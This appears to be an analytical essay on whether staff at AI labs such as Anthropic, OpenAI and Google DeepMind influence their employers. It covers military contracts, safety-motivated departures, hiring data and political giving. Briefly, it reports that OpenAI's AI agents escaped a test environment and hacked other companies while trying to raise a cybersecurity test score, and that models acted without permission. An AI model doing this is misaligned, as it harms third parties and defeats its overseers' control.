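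The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On August 27 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic's wider business (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon already expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

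### Staff at rival labs take Anthropic's side

While Anthropic was negotiating, the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI for the same permission. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 AI staff at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the limits Anthropic wanted. Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided."

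The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, a strategy they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Their reasoning makes sense for labs because, if they all refused, the Pentagon would have no equally good supplier and no lab would lose business to a rival. It also makes sense for employees, since those who object would have no restrained lab to join if every lab accepted.

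The letter had about 200 signatures the day before the deadline and eventually nearly 900, but it did not keep the companies united. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks broke down, and Google followed two months later.

Over 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing the company would harm American competitiveness in AI. Such support for a competitor was unusual, but it required little sacrifice from the signatories and put more pressure on the government than on their own employers.

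### Why did OpenAI revise its contract?

OpenAI's deal allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The deal drew an immediate backlash, and three days later the company agreed to stricter terms. These barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers, which the original contract had not ruled out. Chief executive Sam Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

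Altman told staff in an internal post that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy." Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) judged that part of his social media campaign that weekend was meant to calm employees, many of whom had signed the open letter.

Amodei held a less charitable version of the same view. The Times of India's *Anthropic CEO sends letter to employees* quotes a memo in which he told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses." He was not a neutral observer. In the same memo he worried about whether OpenAI's employees would believe Altman's account, so he seems to have thought their opinion was worth competing for.

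The OpenAI case fits the competition argument better than Maven does because many OpenAI researchers could do the same work at Anthropic, which had just refused the terms they disliked. OpenAI responded within days, although only one employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, is widely reported to have resigned over the deal. She said she was leaving on "principle," according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Kalinowski said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had "deserved more deliberation than they got."

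But customers were protesting at the same time. Some boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. OpenAI might have made the same changes in response to customers alone.

The concession was also limited. Lawyers and OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that words such as "intentional" and "deliberate" might still let the government surveil Americans incidentally. The new wording published by Axios did not cover autonomous weapons. If Amodei was right about OpenAI's motives, a limited concession is unsurprising, because a company that mainly wants to keep its staff has to satisfy them, and they may settle for less than effective protection.

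In his memo, Amodei also complained about Palantir, which had offered both labs software that would supposedly block certain military uses. He said Palantir assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, who had to be placated or kept from seeing the objectionable work. If that is accurate, at least one defense contractor expected AI companies to have trouble with their staff, and its remedy would have left the military's conduct largely unchanged.

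### Did researchers keep Anthropic from settling?

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, led the company's refusal of the Pentagon himself, so no staff revolt was needed, but employees may have made it harder for him to back down. *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards* (Seetharaman, Hu and Dastin) reports that several investors told Reuters in early March that Amodei could not be seen to capitulate without alienating a core group of employees and consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance. These investors wanted a settlement and some were annoyed with Amodei, so they had no obvious reason to make excuses for him, although they were guessing how staff would react.

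Employees were not united against a deal. Later that month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought an acceptable agreement had been very close and were urging the two sides to revive the talks. A Pentagon negotiator had written on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" on wording.

In October, Curi reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal. Her article is mostly about their influence on AI regulation and does not describe what they did in the Pentagon talks. So there is some evidence that staff made it harder for Amodei to compromise, but no known case of them blocking a particular agreement.

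Refusing also had commercial benefits. Reuters put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier, though most of that increase may have had nothing to do with the dispute, because demand for its coding products was already growing fast. The Philadelphia Inquirer suggested that the refusal could help Anthropic recruit idealistic engineers. Even if it did, the savings on pay and recruitment would have had to be very large to offset billions in lost business. The decision is easier to explain by what Anthropic's leaders believed than by the labor market alone.

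### How many engineers object to defense work?

Petitions attract people who feel strongly, so they are a poor guide to opinion across the profession. Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). Fewer than a quarter viewed working on projects funded by the Defense Department negatively, and the rest were split about evenly between positive and neutral. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects, and their main reservation was about how the department would use their work.

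Other surveys also found that objections depend on how the military would use the technology. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Most respondents strongly disapproved of research on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less concerned about military logistics. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Ryseff, Landree and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, found that software engineers at large Silicon Valley companies were comfortable with many military uses of AI, though about a third were uncomfortable with lethal ones.

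These surveys predate the war in Gaza and the 2026 contracts, and they asked whether people were comfortable with a project, which does not show whether they would quit over it. They still help explain why so many protests failed. Even for a lethal project, a company can usually find enough engineers who do not object.

A researcher who improves a general-purpose AI model such as Gemini improves it for the Pentagon as well as for everyone else, and cannot avoid that by moving to another team. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. Everyone who works on the model has to accept its military use or leave, so objectors matter more than they did when Microsoft could offer them a transfer. However, the company does not have to build a separate product for the military, which makes the contract cheap to fulfill and therefore harder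 to give up.

Many engineers regard defense work as a worthy mission. Palantir and Anduril recruit people who want to strengthen the US military, and may get more effort from them or pay them less as a result. Amodei himself wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. To engineers who see defense work this way, a company that turns down a military contract abandons its mission. When Google gave up Maven, it became more attractive to pacifists and less attractive to engineers who wanted to support the armed forces, some of whom could go to companies with fewer scruples about weapons.

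The limits Anthropic defended have wider appeal than a refusal of all military work, because someone can support the military and still oppose surveillance of fellow citizens. That may be why employees of rival labs signed in support of them, and why OpenAI made concessions on surveillance while keeping its contract.

| Case | Demand | Signatories | Exits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build weapons | More than 4,000 | About 12 resigned | Google finished the contract, did not renew it, and made a pledge that it dropped in 2025 |
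| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | Cancel the contract | Dozens at first, a few hundred at most | No widely reported resignations | Microsoft continued until it handed the program to Anduril in 2025 |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, 2021–2024 | End the contract | About 400 in 2021 | Google fired about 50 | Both companies continued |
| OpenAI, Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 900, including Google staff | At least 1 resigned | OpenAI kept the deal but tightened its wording on surveillance |
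| Google, Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 600, later about 1,000 | At least 2 resigned | Google signed on the day staff published their letter |
| Anthropic, Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Management itself refused two uses | No petition against management | No widely reported resignations | The Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers |

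## Do researchers change AI labs because of safety?

Few people resigned over the military contracts, but several prominent researchers have left AI labs over safety. Safety here means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Most of these researchers could easily find other work, and one rival lab, Anthropic, presented itself as more careful than the others. So if competition for workers restrains any companies, it should restrain AI labs.

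Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that two OpenAI executives left in 2020 because they thought the company was putting commercial products ahead of safety. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) says the founders were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology too fast without enough safeguards. These are journalists' accounts, and the founders may also have wanted to run their own company.

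OpenAI's dissenters created an alternative employer for others who shared their concerns. Few workers could do the same, because starting an AI lab requires investors willing to put up a lot of money.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, publicly explained why he left the company in May 2024. His team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time (Fortune, 2024). He also said his team had been short of resources (CNN, 2024). The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after setting it up.

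Later that month Leike joined Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission," in what Lazzaro called an almost identical job. She took the move as a sign that a lab's commitment to safety might become important in recruiting.

Leike's work at the two labs was so similar that the difference between the employers probably explains his move. But a safety researcher has two reasons to care about an employer's attitude to safety. Leike may have objected to OpenAI's effect on the world. He also needed computing power that OpenAI had promised his team and not delivered, and a researcher in any field might leave over a broken promise like that.

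Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 is harder to interpret. In three years at OpenAI, she founded the team that researched how its models should behave, and had recently studied how chatbots should respond to users in emotional distress. At Anthropic she reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Field's *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* quotes her as writing that she was "eager to continue my research at Anthropic," and she did not criticize OpenAI in the posts it quotes. Counting her as someone who left over safety therefore means inferring her motive from her job and her destination.

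Safety staff have also moved the other way. In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro left a safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, a role that covers the risks of advanced AI, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026). Someone who cares about safety might choose the less careful lab because there is more harm to prevent there, as the most altruistic workers do in Tait's model. Scandinaro may have moved for that reason, or because he wanted a bigger job.

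Losing a safety researcher may not hurt a lab's profits much. OpenAI closed Leike's team after he left, which suggests that it did not consider the team essential to its business. A lab has more to fear if the people who make its models more capable also care about safety, but Leike's move is weak evidence of whether they do.

### Do engineers prefer Anthropic?

The best-known figures on engineers come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire also found that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

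SignalFire invests in AI companies and promotes the data platform behind the report as one of its advantages. It does not list Anthropic among its notable investments. The figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. SignalFire did not publish how many people moved in each direction, and it did not mention adjusting for the size of the labs.

When two labs differ in size, more people can move from the larger to the smaller than the reverse, even if employees of both are equally likely to switch. If one lab has 3,000 employees and another has 750, and 2 percent of each lab's staff move to the other, 60 people go one way and 15 go the other, a ratio of 4 to 1. If SignalFire's ratio of 8 to 1 compares such counts, and OpenAI was four times as large as Anthropic, an engineer at OpenAI was only twice as likely to move to Anthropic as one at Anthropic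 was to move to OpenAI.

Hiring also matters, because people can only move to a lab that has a job for them. If both labs in the example grow at the same rate, the larger one has four times as many people to lose but also four times as many new jobs to offer. If job-changers took new jobs at random, equal numbers would move in each direction. A faster-growing lab would, on balance, gain people from a slower-growing one, whatever their sizes.

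*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan 2026) reports data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Research and engineering staff grew by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind. If people took new jobs at random, those rates would lead about 5.6 people to move from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. For OpenAI, the ratio would be about 1.6 to 1.

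By this rough estimate, rapid hiring could account for about half of DeepMind's 11-to-1 ratio, but much less of the ratio for OpenAI, which was also growing fast. OpenAI's losses are therefore better evidence than DeepMind's that engineers preferred Anthropic, but they don't show why.

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
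|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | Not reported |

The arrivals-per-departure figures are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023.

A growing lab also has a high ratio of arrivals to departures because it hires many people. If Anthropic and OpenAI each started a year with 1,000 researchers and engineers and grew at the rates in the table, Anthropic would lose about 70 people that year and OpenAI about 200. So Anthropic still seems better at keeping its staff, although many of them had just arrived and had little time to leave.

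The retention figures are less impressive than they look. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was small. If Anthropic hired 150 people in that period, its lead over DeepMind amounts to three people. DeepMind also kept 78 percent of its recruits without Anthropic's reputation for safety, though it reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for up to a year.

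SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), published three months later, left the newer AI labs out of its comparison of long-term retention because they had not existed for long enough. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) made the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gave no new figures for moves between labs.

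Zeki's data show that 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months joined Anthropic, 21 percent joined Meta and 14 percent joined OpenAI. Anthropic was the most common destination, but more people went to Meta and OpenAI combined. These data do not update the ratio of 11 to 1 either.

None of these data include people's reasons for moving. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to the freedom it gives its researchers, flexible working, clear career paths and the popularity of Claude among programmers, and did not mention safety.

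### Money, shares and other reasons to move

Meta's recruiting for a new "superintelligence" division in 2025 tested how much money matters to AI researchers. The company offered some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Many accepted, but several soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

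Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic employees. According to OODA Loop, he said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that people were staying anyway. Matching the offers fairly would have meant raising everyone's pay, so Anthropic saves a lot of money if its staff will turn down such offers.

Such refusals alone don't show a mission discount, because the engineers may have expected Anthropic's shares to become worth more than Meta's offer. But recruiters told Business Insider in 2024 that employees who felt closely aligned with a company's mission were less likely to leave for more money.

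Shares have become a bigger attraction as the labs prepare to sell stock to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). It made its plans public in October in its *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026). Google and Meta are already listed, so their shares have less room to rise. Joining Anthropic in 2026 could therefore be the best choice for someone who only wanted money. This motive should weaken after the listing, so a preference for Anthropic would then be better evidence that people value its mission.

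Two of Google's best-known researchers left within days of each other that June. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind most modern language models, went to OpenAI. Google had earlier spent more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, went to Anthropic.

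Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported both moves but quoted neither man on his reasons. It said that when such researchers choose an employer, they generally consider the money, access to computing power, the lab's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. Only the last has much to do with restraining harmful conduct, and researchers disagree about which leaders are responsible.

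Changes at DeepMind could explain Jumper's move to Anthropic as well as concern for safety could. Over the previous year, the lab had moved most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper to other projects. Two of his coauthors on that paper soon followed him to Anthropic, perhaps to keep working with him.

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these reasons is about safety, and people frustrated that Google was behind may have wanted it to move faster.

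DeepMind's experience does support the idea that a company becomes less attractive to researchers when it abandons its mission. Many of its researchers had joined to do open-ended science, and one former engineer said that "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In 2025 DeepMind also introduced a six-month delay on publishing some sensitive research, mainly to keep it from competitors. Zeki's researchers thought that tighter publication rules might have made the lab less attractive. If so, researchers were put off by limits on their scientific work rather than by the lab taking risks with safety.

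In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined the Anthropic team responsible for the large training runs that give Claude its abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He is the kind of researcher whose departure hurts a lab most, but his job at Anthropic is to make models more capable.

Researchers also change labs for personal reasons. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded, saying the role was affecting her health. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI. According to Axios, some researchers are in a hurry to earn as much as they can before AI takes over more of their work.

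Amodei has worried about recruits who join Anthropic for the money instead of the mission, according to one unnamed source quoted by Axios. He has reason to worry because Anthropic is growing so fast. At 152 percent a year, people who were there two years ago would make up only 16 percent of the research and engineering staff, even if nobody had left. If most of the newcomers care mainly about money, Anthropic would lose fewer people by abandoning restraint than its early reputation suggests.

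### Leaving the labs altogether

Some researchers who object to their lab's conduct do not join a rival. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

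Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, announced in The New York Times that she was leaving OpenAI because it had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot things they might tell nobody else, and she feared that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules" about protecting them. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made money, and the company could have resolved it by dropping the advertisements.

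Tech Brew grouped these two resignations with those of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and saw ethical concerns as what linked them. But the xAI co-founders posted friendly farewells, and Musk suggested he had pushed them out. A count of departures from AI labs can easily overstate how many people left because of safety concerns.

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Nolan. He said OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

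Coxon's criticism is a serious problem for the competition argument because he had worked at the lab with the best reputation for safety and still did not consider it safe enough to stay. He helped train models, so concern about safety extends beyond safety teams.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explained that competition makes every leading lab spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. "This is not about one particular company," he wrote. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind also moved into independent safety research.

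These departures are some of the best evidence that researchers will give up money for their principles. METR is a nonprofit and can't offer shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. However, people who leave a lab can usually keep the shares they have already earned, so early employees can afford to leave on principle when a new recruit with student loans can't. Some people may also leave because they expect to build a bigger reputation outside the labs.

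### Who gains when a researcher quits the industry?

Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, and one is more careful than the other. The effect of 50 people leaving depends on which lab they leave and where they go.

| What happens | Researchers at the less careful lab | Researchers at the more careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| 50 move from the less careful lab to the more careful one | 950 | 1,050 |
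| 50 leave the less careful lab for nonprofits | 950 | 1,000 |
| 50 leave each lab for nonprofits | 950 | 950 |
| 50 leave the more careful lab for nonprofits | 1,000 | 950 |

If two labs are the same size and 50 researchers move from the less careful one to the other, the less careful lab ends up 100 researchers behind, compared with 50 if they had left the industry. If both labs lose people equally, neither falls behind, so neither has a competitive reason to change. If only the more careful lab loses people, it ends up worse off than its rival. Sharma, Coxon and Benton all left Anthropic, which is unsurprising if people who worry about safety tend to join it.

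A lab also has less reason to improve if its critics object to the whole industry. OpenAI might have kept Leike by giving his team the computing power it had promised. To keep Coxon, Anthropic would probably have had to stop racing its rivals, which would hurt the company far more than losing one engineer. The labs could agree to slow down together, but Benton points out that such an agreement might currently break antitrust law.

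Many safety researchers Benton knows fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Working for an independent evaluator partly addresses this concern because they can still use their expertise to check the labs, but the more careful lab loses their help.

Enough departures might slow every lab by making skilled researchers scarcer. Benton would welcome that, since he thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win. But the known departures are far too few to have this effect. If 200 of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data quit the industry over safety, the labs would lose less than 1 percent of their researchers and engineers. Anthropic has been hiring 22 people for each one who leaves.

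The departures may have more effect through politics. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A law could restrain every lab at once, which is closer to what Coxon and Benton want than a better offer from one lab. But this pressure comes from voters and legislators, and a lab would face it even if it could replace Coxon the next day.

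### How have the labs responded?

Moves such as Leike's suggest that some researchers prefer a more careful employer, and the resignations suggest that a few will leave the industry if they can't find one they trust. The number of such researchers is uncertain because public statements don't reliably reveal motives. OpenAI used to make employees sign strict agreements not to criticize the company, so some people may have left over safety without saying so. Others may have talked about principles when they left mostly for a higher salary.

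Evidence that labs became more restrained in order to keep safety researchers is much weaker. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI closed their team. In February 2026 it also dissolved a seven-person team meant to keep its work true to its founding mission, according to a Platformer report cited by Tech Brew. The team's leader said its research was finishing. A company worried about losing safety researchers would have had reason to keep both teams, although OpenAI may have moved some of the work elsewhere.

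When Sutskever founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence, and began recruiting, OpenAI reportedly offered some employees retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in additional shares, to stop them from joining him, according to Nolan. So OpenAI took the threat of losing people to a lab with a safety mission seriously, but its documented response was to pay them more. If such offers are enough to keep researchers who are worried about safety, a rich lab can retain them without becoming safer.

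## Have AI lab employees changed what their employers do?

Researchers who stay at a lab may still change it if their managers think they could leave. In June 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that he had no plans to make a second $25 million donation to a political group that some of them had openly criticized. OpenAI has also begun to support state AI laws after resisting regulation. Employees claim some credit for both changes. But OpenAI's managers had other reasons to change course after the company's AI agents broke into another company that summer.

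### The donation Brockman did not make

The group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, an organization that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that it has campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. The group expected another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but the money did not arrive that quarter or the next, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

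At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the group, according to Inc. (2026). On June 1, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a blog post on the subject for staff, Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. OpenAI said in the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he did not plan to give more.

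This message is the best evidence that employees influenced him. He never announced the decision publicly, and he probably would have if he had mainly wanted to please voters or journalists. But he was writing to the people who had complained, so he had a reason to tell them what they wanted to hear. The payment was also already late by the May meeting. Brockman said in an interview that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, so he may have had doubts of his own.

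That July, according to Stan, some OpenAI staff promised over $200,000 in total to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes OpenAI workers' political giving as aligned with that of their direct competitor. These donations came too late to have caused Brockman's decision, but they suggest that some employees felt strongly enough to spend their own money. The Guardrails Alliance credits the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

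Employee pressure is probably why Brockman dropped the payment. Without it, he would still have faced criticism from outside, but he might well have made the payment late, since the harm he described to staff was to the company and the people in it.

The concession they won was small, though. Giving way saved Brockman $25 million. Leading the Future had also received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it got $75 million from the two donors instead of $100 million. The donation was also Brockman's own, so his decision cost OpenAI no revenue.

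### Why did OpenAI back the state bills?

OpenAI's position on regulation matters more to the public than Brockman's donations. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers in several states. She reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a senior OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology.

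An unnamed OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. This is almost exactly the competition argument, but it is one investor's opinion, and we don't know whether OpenAI's managers share it or acted on it.

The investor's reasoning is plausible because top researchers are expensive to replace. Suppose a lab has 50 researchers who would each cost $100 million to replace, and opposing a bill makes each of them 3 percentage points more likely to leave. Opposition then costs the lab $150 million on average. If complying with the bill would cost only $30 million, the lab should support it, even if nobody has resigned or threatened to.

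An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions are ultimately driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it is advancing.

The events of that summer support this account. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI safety law it had opposed, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

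But OpenAI had begun to soften its public position before the hack. In its June 1 post, it said that it supported "thoughtful regulation" and rigorous testing of powerful AI systems. Employees were already questioning its links to Leading the Future by then. A general statement like this commits a company to much less than supporting a particular bill does.

People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash against AI. The executives expected some regulation whatever they did, so they tried to shape the rules instead of simply resisting them. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI hired three people with ties to both parties in September to work on state policy. A company that expects a law to pass can gain goodwill by endorsing it late, and may get a say in the details.

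The hack also makes it harder to separate these explanations, because it alarmed both researchers and managers. Altman may have changed OpenAI's position because the hack worried him, because it worried his staff, or because it made regulation more likely.

OpenAI would probably have become more willing to accept regulation after the hack even if its staff had been content, because it would have been awkward to tell legislators that AI companies needed no new rules. Employees may have made it move sooner or support a stricter bill than it would have otherwise. Its late support for the California bill could mean that staff won a long argument or that managers decided the bill was going to pass. It would help to know how a lab with a less vocal staff responded to the same bills.

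### A petition that chief executives could sign

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

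The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of a pause later.

The statement had over 1,100 signatures on its first day and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories from each lab with the number of its employees on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces the comparison in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

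| Company | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) | Signatories on July 28 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,600 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,500 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,200 | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's share is the highest, as one would expect if people worried about AI tend to join it. But its chief executive had also signed, so employees there risked less by signing. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on a list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, because they didn't feel safe signing publicly or didn't want to.

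The cautious wording attracted people with different opinions, as The Decoder pointed out. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague who signed opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Many of the most senior signatories would probably not have signed a more forceful demand.

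Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. They risked little by doing so, because it called for the government to prepare for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. The Trump administration had also spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules, forcing Anthropic to suspend two for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. A lab in that position might welcome a more predictable system whatever its staff thought. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence about whether employees can restrain an employer that does not want to change.

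Pausing training costs a company more than endorsing a statement. According to Nolan, both companies took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. The hack was probably OpenAI's main reason, and the company would probably have paused for a time even if nobody had signed anything. Altman said the hack had forced the company to pause, and thezvi, writing the day after the statement appeared, already knew that OpenAI had at least partly paused. Several outside experts also thought the hack might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development until it had better controls.

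The pause was brief. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model.

In the earlier example, a small chance of losing researchers was enough to change a lab's position on a law that would cost it $30 million. If a long pause would cost the lab $2 billion, each of its 50 top researchers would have to become 40 percentage points more likely to leave for the pause to be worthwhile. Employees are therefore much more likely to win a lab's support for a bill than to stop development of a new model. A pause would be cheaper under a rule that applied to every lab, since no lab would fall behind its rivals. The signatories wanted this kind of arrangement.

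### Staff who criticize their own lab

Some employees have since criticized their own companies more directly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two researchers still there publicly supported some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that among staff at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," Nolan reported.

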